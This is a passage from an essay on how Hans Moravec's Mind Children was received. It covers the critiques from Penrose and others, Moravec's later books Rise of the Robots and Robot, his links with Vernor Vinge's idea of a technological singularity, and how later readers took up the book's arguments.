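Penrose had just defended the third position in his book *The Emperor's New Mind*. He complained that Moravec assumed the first without telling readers that anyone disputed it. He pointed out that if the second is right, machines without feelings would rule the planet in Moravec's future. Penrose's position has persuaded few people who work on AI or the brain, but his complaint doesn't depend on it. Waldrop made much the same complaint while holding the opposite view.

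Penrose was also right about the strangest proposal in the book, that computers could bring back the dead by working out the past from the present. He called it a total misconception, because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough. The difficulty is clear in a passage that Leithauser quotes, where Moravec's simulator makes random choices and produces different plausible histories. The people in these histories might be as real as anyone, if Moravec was right about patterns, but most would be people who had never lived.

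Penrose objected mainly that Moravec did not separate established science from wild guesses. The criticism is fair, since Moravec had set out to be more rigorous. Moravec wrote Penrose an open letter the same month, and the two later debated on television and at NASA's headquarters. Moravec also debated Weizenbaum, who considered the book dangerous.

Moravec later supplied some of what the reviewers had found missing. In *Rise of the Robots* he acknowledged that brilliant people disagreed about whether a computer could do everything a brain does, and he described what would prove him wrong. If robots had as much computing power as a brain and still could not match some human or animal skill, brains must have an ability that computers lack. According to *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his 1998 book *Robot* suggests how people could live comfortably in a fully automated economy.

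### Vinge, *Robot* and later readers

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had proposed in 1983 that machines more intelligent than people would bring a "singularity", a point beyond which nobody could foresee events. Moravec acknowledged in *Mind Children* that Vinge had contributed to the book's ideas. Vinge in turn cited *Mind Children* in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* for the steady improvement of computer hardware. Largely because of that trend, he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

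Vinge presented the essay at a NASA symposium in Cleveland where Moravec also spoke, and the proceedings contain papers by both. Moravec's paper was called "The Universal Robot", a title he used for articles that were printed at least eight times between 1991 and 1999. In February 1999 he wrote a short report called "Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity".

*Robot* grew partly out of a manuscript called *Mind Age*, which never appeared under that title. The column reproduced in *Moravec's Mind Age* describes a future in which most people are idle and content, while a few adventurous ones move into robot bodies or cyberspace. The columnist, a book reviewer for *Analog*, remarked that many of these ideas were already familiar to science fiction readers, who found them enchanting, while others found them terrifying. In a mailing list post, *Moravec's "Robot"*, GBurch1 (1998)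 found the same basic ideas in *Robot* as in *Mind Children*, with more detail on the four generations of robots.

Hardly any of these readers mention the essays. The main reviewers of 1988 to 1990 treat the argument as new, and Lingua Franca's 1998 account begins with the book. Hayles and Carlsmith cite the book, and Yudkowsky built his imaginary conversation around it. Narayanan traces Moravec's paradox to 1988, although Moravec had worked out the explanation by 1984. After the release of ChatGPT, a blogger named Picciano saw Moravec's name in a newspaper column and then read *Mind Children*.

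The essays had their own readers, including McCarthy, the subscribers to *Analog*, and the Caltech student who received an early article on mind transfer. Most of the subscribers probably read the argument as one article in a fiction magazine, and without the book it might not have spread further.
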